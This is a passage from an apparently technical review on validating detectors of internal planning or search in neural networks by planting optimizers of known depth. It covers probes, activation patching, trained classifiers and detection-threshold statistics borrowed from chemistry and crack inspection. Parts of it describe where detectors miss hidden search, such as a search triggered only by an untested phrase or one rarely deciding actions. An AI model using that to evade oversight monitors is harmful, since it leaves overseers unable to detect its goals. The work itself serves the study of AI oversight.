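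| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A detector that only read activations would rank the probe for the next box above the probe for the player's direction, but edits through either probe seldom changed anything. Even edits through the most effective probe often failed, partly because the network would not push a box into a place from which it could not recover it. The researchers had edited only the square where the box stood, and the rest of the plan still contradicted the edit. Edits through a probe can therefore have little effect because the plan withstands them, as well as because the network doesn't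 use the plan.

Direct edits to the box channels worked in 86.3 percent of cases, slightly more than the best case for the box probe. Taufeeque and colleagues also went beyond single moves and interfered with how the network builds and chooses its plans:

- They built a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. When they cut the connections through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active and the network could not settle on one.
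- When a path runs into a wall, the network marks the wall with negative activation, which spreads back along the path and erases it. The researchers made those values positive across 512 levels. In the long-range channels, the neighbouring part of the failed path then survived in 85.1 percent of cases. In the short-range channels, it survived in 48.9 percent.
- They loaded two half-finished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it took the shorter one.

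The third result confirms that the network favours short routes only because they usually connect first.

Whether this amounts to search depends on the definition. The 2024 study defined search much as Hubinger and colleagues do. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare plans by their value, because a probe for each plan's value had failed and the benefit of thinking time did not correlate with the work a standard search algorithm needed. The 2025 study found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them, and called the network an optimizer. Planting a search with a written program would avoid this dispute, because experimenters would know what counts as a correct verdict before they ran the detector.

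The success of interventions should depend on effective share, because an edit succeeds only if the edited plan decides the action. Interventions should fail first on a search that runs but seldom decides the action, where probes should do well. Testers could lower the detection threshold by measuring changes in the probability of each action. In the chess puzzles that Leela got wrong, patching still shifted the probability of the winning move. Interventions should also miss a one-step search, since it has no later step to edit.

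### Where the plan fades

The Sokoban network's plans have a limited reach. On one level enlarged to 40 by 40 squares, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the plan grow outwards from the boxes and targets but fade after 10 to 15 squares, so the two ends never met. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, which did not require stronger connections.

The network's behaviour shows the same limit. On levels made of one long zig-zag corridor, it solved every board up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, no matter how many thinking steps the researchers gave it. A tester who used only large zig-zag boards would see no benefit from extra steps and might conclude that the network does not plan, even though its channels contain unfinished plans. A planner can fail a planning test because the task is too hard for it or because it is a weak planner.

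This limit is measured in squares along a path, whereas the box probe's 50 steps include the player's walks between boxes, so the limit does not imply a search depth of 10 to 15. The network also builds its paths from both ends, so two short pieces can make a longer route.

The limit offers a way to vary the planner's strength. When the researchers multiplied the strength of the connections that update the memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag boards of up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could trap it in a loop, with activity elsewhere on the board changing chaotically. An experimenter could lower the multiplier in small steps to produce a series of planners with shorter and shorter reach and almost identical weights. This is a proposal, and the experimenter would need to check at every setting that the weaker connections shorten plans without damaging the network in other ways.

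### Rhymes in language models

Language models have less visible structure than a game board, so researchers look for tasks in which a later word constrains earlier ones. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave 14 models from three families the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and had them write the second. They tested whether the rhyme was already settled at the newline between the two lines.

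As a negative control, they first trained probes on ordinary text to predict the word a given number of tokens ahead, where a token is a word or part of one. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far more accurately than the control probes did at that distance. The gap in accuracy between the newline and the first word of the second line also grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

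The control prevents general predictability from being mistaken for planning, but it does not establish that the models use the information the probe reads. To test that, Ma and Rui used activation patching. They replaced the activations at the newline with those from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear", and counted how many second lines now rhymed with that word.

| Model | Rhyme changed after copying the newline | Rhyme changed after copying the last word |
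|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3 70B | 2% | 75% |

These figures come from replacing the activity in every layer at once. In the ten smaller models not shown in the table, copying the activity at the newline changed the rhyme at most 7 percent of the time. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. In that model, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline, and swapping the activity along that path alone changed the rhyme 57 percent of the time.

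A detector built on probes would have flagged the largest model in each family, while one built on interventions would have flagged only Gemma. The estimate for Gemma is imprecise because it is based on five pairs of prompts, and at the best single layer the rate varied from 40 to 90 percent between pairs. The result also does not show that Gemma searches, since a model can prepare for a later word by carrying a required sound forward from one line to the next without comparing any alternatives.

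### Information a model carries but does not use

The Qwen and Llama results have a simple explanation. A model that ends its first line with "fright" can attend to that word when it generates the rhyme. As it processes the newline, it may copy some information about "fright" there. The probe reads the copy and correctly predicts "night", since few common words fit. The model uses the original word, so changing the copy has no effect.

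Whenever an action depends on a fact that the network already represents, a good enough probe can work out the action from that fact, even if the network has not yet done so. The probe then does part of the planning itself. Using simple probes reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because even a simple probe can learn which words rhyme and use that to predict a rhyme the network has not yet chosen.

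Results also depend on when the model is probed. Arghal and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B before and after its written reasoning. The activations held more of the grid's layout and longer-range plans before the reasoning, and mostly information about the next move after it. A tester who probed only after the reasoning would therefore measure a shallower plan than one who probed before it, even for the same decision.

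As with the redundant goal heads, a failed edit doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the information. Ma and Rui replaced every layer at the newline, which replaced any copies at that position but left the original word, which most of their models relied on.

### Requiring both kinds of evidence in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, combine decoding and intervention in one detector. They use a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, into many separate features. They label a feature as planning only if it promotes a word that the model will write later, and if suppressing the feature early removes that word from the output and changes both the next word and at least one word in between. If suppression works only immediately before the later word, they call the feature improvisation.

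Testing every feature at every position in a 100-token prompt would take about 42 million tests. The researchers therefore first selected the 20,000 to 30,000 cases that mattered most for the next word, then tested related features together.

One programming task asked for the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Just before the model opened the first bracket of this formula, one group of features was already promoting the "2" in the last factor. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model abandoned the formula and wrote a recursive function that gave wrong answers.

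They ran the detector on 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. It labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabelled. Some of the unclear cases involved a later word that was already in the prompt, so the model could have been copying it. In others, suppression turned the output into nonsense, which might mean that it had removed a plan or just broken the model. The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

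The detector found no planning in Gemma-2-2B on a rhyming prompt. Nainani and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, planned candidate rhymes before starting the line. Gemma-2-2B may not plan its rhymes ahead, or it may plan them too weakly for these criteria to detect.

Requiring both criteria should produce fewer false alarms than requiring one, but more misses. The combined detector should miss optimizers below the higher of the two thresholds, so it would miss a search that leaves a clear trace but seldom decides the output. The second criterion also excludes any plan that changes a later word without changing the words before it.

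### Classifiers trained on graded examples

The detectors in the last family are classifiers trained to separate models that experimenters believe to be more goal-directed from models they believe to be less so. Building one requires no theory of what a plan looks like. The classifier can respond to any difference between the two groups, so what it detects depends on which models the experimenters choose for each.

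Xu and Rivera's classifier ranked language models trained on one token, ten tokens and all tokens in the expected order. When they instead trained the classifier on the ten-token and all-token models, it rated the one-token models as the sparsest, although none were in its training data. The ordering therefore held outside the range of the training examples as well as within it.

The experiments in simpler settings are less encouraging. Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. They calculated the best behaviour for half of them and assigned random behaviour to the rest. A classifier learned to separate the two groups, and the most useful clue was whether an agent chose to stay put. But when both groups behaved optimally, one for a few rewards and the other for many, the classifiers did not separate them adequately. The language-model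 experiment was meant to imitate this contrast between few and many rewards.

In a game where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, a classifier did learn to separate agents trained with few rewards from those trained with many. Xu and Rivera then tried it on agents whose place on the scale seemed clear:

- They added a tree search of 1,000 iterations to some agents. The classifier rated them about as goal-directed as the agents without it, and with less confidence.
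- They scrambled 70 to 80 of an agent's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The rating stayed roughly the same.
- They exchanged actions in a way that changed what the taxi did but preserved whether it stayed in place. The rating again hardly changed.

Xu and Rivera suspected that the classifier was responding to how often the taxi stood still. They describe these results as inconclusive and note that they had no ground truth for goal-directedness, which planted optimizers would provide. The tree-search comparison is already close to a planting experiment because it adds a known search to an existing agent, and the detector missed that search.

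A trained classifier should respond to whichever measure of optimizer strength varied across its training examples. If the optimizers in those examples differed in search depth but all searched at every decision, the classifier may not have learned to recognise one that searches rarely. It should fail first on optimizers weaker than any in its training set, and it may also fail on strong ones if the experimenter plants them by a different method.

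### Why sparse training loss is a doubtful stand-in for search

Xu and Rivera argue that sparse rewards require foresight because the individual moves along a long route earn no reward by themselves. The language-model experiment replaced these rare rewards with rare corrections, each at one random token in a sequence.

These are different kinds of sparsity. In the language-model version, every token still has its own correct answer, and the model never has to write one token for the sake of a later one. If a sequence has *T* tokens and ∇ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the correction to the weights from token *i*, a randomly chosen token gives an average correction of

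(∇ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ∇ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ∇ℓ<sub>*T*</sub>) / *T*,

which is also the correction from training on all the tokens together. The one-token models therefore learned from a noisier version of the same lesson. With 200 tokens in a sequence, they would have received one answer for every 200 that the other models received. The classifier could have ranked the models by how noisy their training was, or by how far it had changed them.

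To separate these explanations, experimenters could train a control model on all tokens but add enough noise to the corrections to match the noise in the one-token version. If the classifier scored both models alike, it would be detecting noise. To imitate sparse reward more closely, experimenters could let the model write a whole solution and reward only the final answer, so that earlier words would get credit based on the answer they led to.

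Even sparse rewards do not guarantee search. Each taxi agent was a table that stored a value for each action in each situation. After training, the agent took the action with the highest value for its current situation, without comparing possible futures. It could still act well on rewards many steps away because training had already factored later consequences into the stored values. On the scales used here, agents trained with few rewards had the same search depth as agents trained with many. The training signal is therefore a poor measure of dose, and experimenters would do better to grade the search itself.

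### How the detectors should disagree

If these predictions are right, a few plants that are each weak in one respect would produce different patterns of hits and misses. The table's entries are all predictions, and they assume that every detector has the same false alarm rate, that extra time deepens the search where its program allows, and that the probe's training labels come from the search. The table leaves out trained classifiers, whose entries would depend on their training examples.

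| Planted optimizer | Extra thinking time | Moved goal | Probe for later actions | Edited plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step search, goal supplied, makes every decision | Miss | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Deep search, goal stored in the weights, makes every decision | Hit | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Deep search at every decision, but habit overrules it 99 times in 100 | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| Deep search that runs only on one kind of request | Hit on those requests | Hit on those requests | Hit on those requests | Hit on those requests |

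The third plant would be hard to distinguish from the Qwen and Llama models, where probes also succeeded and edits failed. Recording the probability of each possible action during the edits could separate them. Changing an overruled plan should still shift those probabilities slightly, as it did in the chess network, but changing a copy that the model never reads should not change them.

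## From hits and misses to a detection threshold

Experimenters must turn hits and misses into a number to check predictions about where detectors fail. They first fix the detector's false alarm rate on matched controls. Then they run the detector on many independently trained networks at each dose and fit a curve to the hit rates. Finally, they read the detection threshold off the curve and raise it to allow for the limited number of networks. Most of this procedure comes from analytical chemistry and the inspection of metal parts, where people have long needed to know what their instruments can miss.

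### Fixing the false alarm rate

Most detectors return a score, so experimenters need a cut-off above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the cut-off produces more hits at every dose but also more false alarms, so comparing two detectors' thresholds is fair only at the same false alarm rate.

To set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, experimenters run the detector on matched controls and choose the score that 5 percent of them exceed. They should then check the cut-off on fresh controls. Five alarms among 100 controls are still compatible with a true rate of about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 59 fresh controls produce no alarms, experimenters can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, because the chance of no alarms at a 5 percent rate is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, just under 0.05.

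Some detectors return only a verdict, which leaves no cut-off to adjust. Experimenters can then correct the hit rate instead:

corrected hit rate = (hit rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate).

With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the correction lowers a hit rate of 30 percent to 26 percent. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) applied this correction to detectors that watch for gradually growing errors in a simulated robot's sensors. On one robot, different detector settings raised alarms in 12 to 44 percent of runs with almost no error, and their thresholds appeared to differ. After the correction, the thresholds were all about 0.002 on Hong's scale, so most of the apparent difference had come from false alarms.

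### The cut-off and the detection limit

A cut-off on the score is different from a threshold on the dose, but chemists once used the same words for several such quantities. In 1968 the chemist Lloyd Currie applied eight common ways to calculate a "detection limit" to one measurement of radioactivity. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account by NIST, the US standards institute where he worked.

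Currie distinguished the critical level, the reading above which a chemist reports a detection, from the detection limit, the smallest true amount that the chemist can reliably detect. An instrument's readings vary even when a sample contains none of the substance, and σ is the standard deviation of these blank readings. If the chemist knows the average blank reading well, the critical level is 1.64σ above it, and only 5 percent of blanks exceed that level. The detection limit is 3.29σ, the true amount that will produce a reading above the critical level 95 percent of the time. It has to be larger than 1.64σ because a sample containing 1.64σ of the substance would read below the critical level half the time.

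If the chemist has to measure a fresh blank alongside each sample, both readings add uncertainty, so the two levels rise to 2.33σ and 4.65σ. Currie also defined a determination limit, 10σ for a well-known blank, above which the chemist can measure the amount to within about 10 percent. *Limits of Detection and Quantification in Analytical Chemistry* (2019) describes his approach as the internationally accepted scientific basis for such limits.

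In a planted-optimizer test, the matched controls correspond to the blanks, the cut-off to the critical level, and the detection threshold to the detection limit. A detector may be able to detect a search at doses below the determination limit, where it cannot yet measure the search's depth. Currie's multiples assume that readings follow a bell curve with the same spread at every dose. Readings from planted networks could easily violate that assumption, because planting works better in some networks than in others. Counting the hits at each dose does not require the assumption.

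### Networks are the trials, not inputs

Suppose an experimenter plants a four-step search in one network, runs the detector on 3,000 inputs and gets 2,900 hits. This is strong evidence about that network, but the threshold is a claim about four-step searches in general. A second network, trained from a different random start, might store its search in a form that the detector misses on nearly every input.

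A standard formula shows how little the extra inputs are worth. With *N* networks, *m* inputs to each, and a correlation of ρ between the verdicts on any two inputs to the same network,

effective number of trials = *Nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, testing one network on 3,000 inputs provides as much information as 2 independent trials. Testing thirty networks on 100 inputs each provides as much as 59, with the same number of detector runs. The simplest safeguard is to combine the results for each network into one verdict, by a rule fixed in advance, and count each network as one trial. Each network needs its own training run, since thirty lightly modified copies of one planted network would share its peculiarities.

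Studies of benchmark contamination, in which a model has seen test questions during training, follow the same principle. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) treats all of a model's answers to one question as a single outcome, because counting them separately would inflate the sample. *CleanScore* counts training runs when it tests its audit on models with planted exposure to the public wording of test questions. It compares ten exposed runs with ten control runs in each of two model families. In SmolLM2-360M, exposure raised the measured advantage by 2.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 3.4. In Qwen2.5-0.5B the estimate was 4.3 points, but the runs varied about four times as much and the interval included zero, an uncertainty that an analysis counting questions could have missed.

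### An invented trial at four depths

In this invented trial, experimenters plant searches of four depths in 120 networks, 30 at each depth, with the false alarm rate already fixed.

| Search depth | Networks | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 32% |
| 4 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 73% |
| 8 | 30 | 29 | 97% | 94% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100 percent. If *p* is the chance of a hit and *d* is the depth, the curve has the form

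ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log<sub>2</sub>(*d*).

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of a hit. The values of *a* and *b* that make the observed hits and misses most probable are about −2.5 and 1.75. Because depth enters as a logarithm to base 2, each doubling of depth multiplies the odds of a hit by *e*<sup>1.75</sup>, or nearly 6.

At a hit rate of 50 percent, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log<sub>2</sub>(*d*) is 2.5 / 1.75 = 1.43 and the depth is about 2.7. At 90 percent, the odds are 9 and their logarithm is 2.2, so log<sub>2</sub>(*d*) is (2.2 + 2.5) / 1.75 = 2.68 and the depth is about 6.4. Search depth must be a whole number, so this estimate rounds up to 7.

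Testing another 120 networks would give a slightly different curve. With one fewer hit at depth 8, for example, the 90 percent point would move from 6.4 to about 7. The estimate is roughly as likely to be too low as too high, and a low estimate is dangerous because it would lead people to rely on the detector for searches that it often misses. Experimenters therefore report an upper confidence bound, set so that only about 5 percent of such trials would give a bound below the true value.

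Experimenters can find the bound by trying higher and higher depths. For each depth, they find the best-fitting curve that reaches 90 percent exactly there, then compare the probability of the data under that curve with their probability under the best-fitting curve overall. They stop when the first probability is too small relative to the second. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on crack-detection equipment, this likelihood ratio method comes closer to its stated confidence for hit-or-miss data than an older alternative.

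For the invented trial, the bound is a depth of about 9, which is deeper than any search tested. The experimenters therefore have not established a 90 percent threshold within the range they tested, even though the detector caught 29 of the 30 deepest searches. With 120 networks at each depth and the same hit rates, the bound would fall to about 7.5.

### Planted cracks

Materials engineers have tested inspectors with planted flaws for decades. They mix metal specimens containing cracks of known size with unflawed ones, ask inspectors to report what they find, and plot the probability of detection against crack size. The Department of Defense handbook defines the aim as determining the largest crack that the system can miss, rather than the smallest it can detect. Engineers summarise the curve by *a*<sub>90/95</sub>, the crack size that inspectors detect 90 percent of the time, with 95 percent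 confidence. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023) standardises the statistical analysis.

The handbook's advice on choosing crack sizes applies directly to search depths. In the 1980s, engineers spaced crack sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, as the invented trial does with depths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The handbook now recommends equal steps, because they put more cracks near the 90 percent point and make the estimate of it more precise. In the invented trial, that point falls in the wide gap between 4 and 8. If the experimenters instead spread their 120 networks evenly over depths of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, the standard error of the 90 percent point, measured in doublings, should fall by about 15 percent.

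Small cracks are hard to make and often turn out larger than intended, so the handbook urges engineers to check their sizes. Test cracks should also resemble real ones. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) recommends using cracks produced by repeated loading rather than machined notches, which probably vary less than real cracks do. Optimizers compiled from a program are like the notches. They come in exact sizes, but a detector that finds all of them may still miss optimizers produced by training, which vary more.

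The person or program that runs the detector can affect detection as much as the flaw does. The handbook forbids testing only the best inspector. Parker and colleagues propose testing at least ten inspectors and publishing the crack size at which 90 percent of inspectors would meet the standard. If a detector uses an automated investigator or a newly trained probe, experimenters could likewise repeat the trial with different investigators or training runs. But the handbook calls it a common misconception that repeated inspections improve detection. For example, if a probe cannot read a network's search, running the same probe again will not help.

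### Why 29 hits out of 29 is enough

Experimenters who care about only one dose don't need a curve. If the true hit rate at that dose were 90 percent, the chance of 29 hits in 29 networks would be 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 4.7 percent, and even less if the hit rate were lower. A perfect score on 29 networks therefore supports a hit rate of at least 90 percent at 95 percent confidence. A perfect score on 28 networks would not be enough, since 0.9<sup>28</sup> is about 5.2 percent.

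The invented trial had 29 hits at depth 8 as well, but in 30 networks. With that one miss, the data support a hit rate of only about 85 percent at the same confidence. To allow one miss and still show 90 percent, experimenters need 46 networks.

Even a good detector will often fail this test. A detector with a true hit rate of 95 percent would score 29 out of 29 only 23 percent of the time. At a true hit rate of 98 percent, it would do so 56 percent of the time. Experimenters must choose the number of networks in advance, because the calculation no longer holds if they keep adding networks until they see 29 hits in a row. The result covers only one depth, so applying it to deeper searches means assuming that they are at least as easy to detect.

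### Curves that shift, level off or fall

A detector can be worse than another in two ways that a test at a single dose can't distinguish. The table illustrates both with three invented detectors. Detector A follows the curve from the invented trial. Detector B needs a search twice as deep to reach the same hit rate as A. Detector C can't recognise the search in about 22 percent of networks, however deep the search is.

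| Search depth | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 32% | 8% | 25% |
| 4 | 73% | 32% | 57% |
| 8 | 94% | 73% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 94% | 77% |
| 32 | 100% | 99% | 78% |

At depth 8, detectors B and C look equally good. But B reaches 90 percent at a depth of about 13, while C never does. Detector C has no 90 percent threshold, and experimenters who fit an ordinary logistic curve to it would invent one, because that curve always rises towards 100 percent. They can avoid this by fitting a floor *f* for false alarms and a ceiling *c*:

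*p* = *f* + (*c* − *f*) × logistic curve.

To estimate the ceiling, experimenters need several doses well above the point where the curve flattens. A low ceiling could mean that some networks store their search in an unreadable form, or that planting failed in some of them.

Pinto (2026) found in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* that measuring the effect of steering at a single strength can be misleading. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers had compared steering in chatbots and in agents by dividing one effect by the other. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so the result depended on the strength chosen. In two cases, the agent's curves of effect against strength had shifted in opposite directions from each other, yet at one strength in each the ratios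 were 1.00 and 1.04. A sideways shift fitted better than a change of height in all five cases, although in three the curve also changed shape.

Some curves rise and then fall. In one of Pinto's cases, the effect reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, where the model's output had become incoherent. The fitted curve sloped downwards and put its midpoint at 37, beyond the collapse. The agent appeared to need a much higher dose than the chatbot when judged by this midpoint, but a lower one when judged by the point at which the effect first passed one half. Pinto excluded the case from the main conclusions.

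A similar gap appeared when Hong tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The detectors could catch drift that was just above the threshold or very strong, but at some strengths in between, the robot fell over before any detector had gathered enough evidence.

Suppose the invented trial had a fifth group of 30 networks at depth 16, and the detector caught only 12 of them, perhaps because training had failed to plant such a deep search. A logistic curve fitted to all five groups would put the 90 percent point at a depth of about 67, even though the detector caught 97 percent of searches at depth 8. Experimenters should plot the raw hit rates before fitting anything and check whether the deepest plants work. If the drop in hit rate is real, they should report the range of depths over which the detector is reliable, because a single threshold would wrongly imply that it catches everything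 deeper.

### From a threshold to a boundary

A depth threshold holds for one form of goal and one search share. When experimenters vary all three, the threshold becomes a boundary, made up of every combination at which the hit rate reaches 90 percent. They can extend the fitted curve to find it:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log<sub>2</sub>(depth) + *c* log<sub>2</sub>(share) + *g*.

Here *g* is a separate number for each form of goal. It is zero for a stored goal, and the data determine it for a spread-out one. This avoids having to decide in advance how far apart the forms are.

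In the invented example, suppose *a* and *b* stay at −2.5 and 1.75, *c* is 1, and *g* is −1.2 for a spread-out goal. The estimated boundary, before allowing for confidence, is as follows.

| Search share | Depth needed with a stored goal | Depth needed with a spread-out goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| 25% | 14.2 | 22.8 |

The formula assumes that extra depth can always make up for a smaller share, but this will often be false. If a search runs only after a trigger phrase that the tester never uses, a detector that can find a search only while it is running will miss it at any depth. The formula also assumes that spreading out the goal makes detection harder by the same amount at every share. Experimenters can test this by adding an interaction term, but only if they have planted networks with both a small share and a spread-out goal.

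Experimenters have to vary depth, form of goal and share independently to separate their effects. Parker and colleagues describe how a 1973 study that NASA relied on for the Space Shuttle failed to do this. The cracks it used made it impossible to estimate the separate effect of a crack's proportions on one inspection method.

### Audits that measure what they can miss

In several machine-learning papers from 2026, researchers plant effects of known size and report how often their audits find them. None of the effects is a search, but the papers show what happens when researchers apply these steps to real models and data.

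*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents an audit that looks for the kinds of question on which a language model makes most errors. To see how large a difference chance can produce, they shuffle the labels marking which questions have a given property, and call the shuffled properties decoys. A real property has to stand out from the decoys and then show a difference of at least ten percentage points on fresh questions. The audit easily found a large effect planted in 160 questions about linked tables, where the model failed on 65 percent of questions with long chains of lookups and 7.5 percent of the others. It found nothing on two public benchmarks.

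They then planted smaller effects in simulated data with the same sample sizes. When a property raised the error rate by 5 to 15 points, the audit confirmed it in only 0.4 to 9.7 percent of simulations. The confirmation rate reached 80 percent at a difference of about 36 or 37 points in two of the set-ups, and 46 or 47 in the third. Repantis and colleagues therefore conclude that their benchmark results cannot rule out moderate differences. False alarms were less common with more decoys. In data with no real patterns and the third set-up's sample sizes, the audit confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.4 percent of simulations with 100 decoys and 3.7 percent with 1,000.

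A formula can predict how large an audit needs to be, but the prediction may be poor. Suppose a model has seen a fraction α of a benchmark's questions, and let *e* be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, Shihab and colleagues calculate that an audit needs about

(2.486 / (α*e*))<sup>2</sup>

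questions to detect the contamination 80 percent of the time. If *e* is 1 and the model has seen 10 percent of the questions, that is 618 questions. If it has seen 5 percent, the number rises to 2,472.

To test the formula, they continued training models on a random half of a text collection, so they knew which passages each model had seen. In nine combinations of model and text, a classifier given only the text could not reliably tell the two halves apart. The formula recommended too few passages in all nine, and the audit detected the contamination between 1 and 74 percent of the time, short of the 80 percent target. Simulating the actual test on calibration data worked better, giving detection rates of 78.5 to 92 percent in eight combinations. It gave no sample size for the ninth, where the formula's choice of 22 passages had led to detection only 1 percent of the time. Experimenters planning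 a planted-optimizer test could likewise run simulations based on a pilot trial to estimate how many networks they need.

Shihab and colleagues also planted test questions in a small model's training data in four forms, running the training five times for each form and pairing every run with a matched clean run. Exact copies had the largest effect, at 1.01 standard deviations, followed by paraphrases at 0.70 and questions with shuffled words at 0.44. Planting only the answers had an effect of about zero compared with the clean runs. Both sets of runs showed a drift of 0.19, which could have been mistaken for a small hit without that comparison.

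The decision rule and the kind of plant can also change the threshold. The *CleanScore* audit could reliably detect a planted ten-point advantage when the result only had to exclude zero. Its official rule also requires the result to hold after allowing for differences between original and rewritten questions, and under that rule it flagged the same advantage in only 5 to 11 percent of audits. In a separate experiment, *CleanScore* leaked test questions to four models. Their accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. The audit compares accuracy on the two wordings, so it measures only the 6-point difference between these gains. Testing the audit with a planted difference in wording therefore greatly overstates how well it detects a leak.

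Hong trained networks to predict the next sensor readings of four simulated robots, then added errors to the readings and watched for a rise in prediction error. The study tested 16 strengths of error, with 80 runs for each condition. When the errors grew steadily, every detector's detection rate followed an S-shaped curve from almost zero to almost 100% as the errors got stronger. But all three families of detector missed errors that rose and fell in a regular wave, at every strength.

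Hong's explanation, that the positive and negative parts of the wave cancel out, is doubtful because the detectors monitor squared prediction errors, which errors in either direction can raise. The two shapes also had different sizes at the same nominal strength. A steady error of strength 0.01 grows by 0.01 at every step and reaches 7 after 700 steps, while a wave of strength 0.01 never exceeds 0.01. Size probably doesn't fully explain the misses, since the most sensitive settings caught steady errors that ended at about 0.2 in one robot and missed waves that reached 0.5. But the study doesn't compare the two shapes at equal doses. Experimenters comparing a steady search with one that runs in bursts would need to match them on a measured quantity, such as the number of decisions searched, before attributing a miss to the pattern.

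## Relating the threshold to formal measures of goal-directedness

A detection threshold of depth 6 in one maze may not be comparable to a threshold of depth 6 in another. A search six steps deep may find the best route from any square in a small maze, but in a large maze with one distant exit, it may never reach the exit and so provide no basis for choosing a turn. Researchers also can't rank a detector that needs a depth of 6 against one that needs a search share of 2 percent, because the two numbers are on different scales. A formal measure of goal-directedness could solve both problems if it gave every planted optimizer a single number, calculated the same way in every environment.

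*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much it helps by comparing two predictions of the system's choices, one that assumes the system pursues a certain goal and one that assumes it chooses at random. The score is how much better the first prediction is.

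### How MEG scores a choice

The first prediction needs a model of how a system with the goal would behave. A model of perfect play would fit badly if the system pursued the goal clumsily. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a policy could reach, and for each level they take the policy that reaches it while staying as random as possible. For a single choice, these policies have the form

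π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *U*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ<sub>*a*′</sub> exp(β *U*(*s*, *a*′)),

where *U*(*s*, *a*) is the expected utility of action *a* in state *s*. The number β measures how reliably the policy pursues the goal. At zero it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. For a series of choices, a softened version of the lookahead recursion takes the place of *U*. If *A* actions are available each time, the score of a policy π is

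MEG(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π<sub>β</sub>(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*A*)],

with the sum over all the decisions in an episode and the average over the episodes that π itself produces.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which one holds cheese, and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β is ln 2, because the model then predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of that prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets ln ½ = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

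Multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change MEG, so the arbitrary units of utility don't matter. MEG is always zero for an outcome that the system cannot affect. It adds up over decisions, so its maximum depends on the length of the task. A mouse that scores 0.02 per choice reaches 2 over a hundred choices, nearly three times a perfect mouse's score for a single choice. To compare environments, experimenters would have to divide each score by its maximum, which is the sum of ln *A* over all the decisions.

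If nobody knows what the goal might be, testers can calculate MEG for a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. They must choose which outcomes the functions can refer to. If the functions can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model with utility functions over the text it writes would reveal little.

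### Random actions and easier goals in CliffWorld

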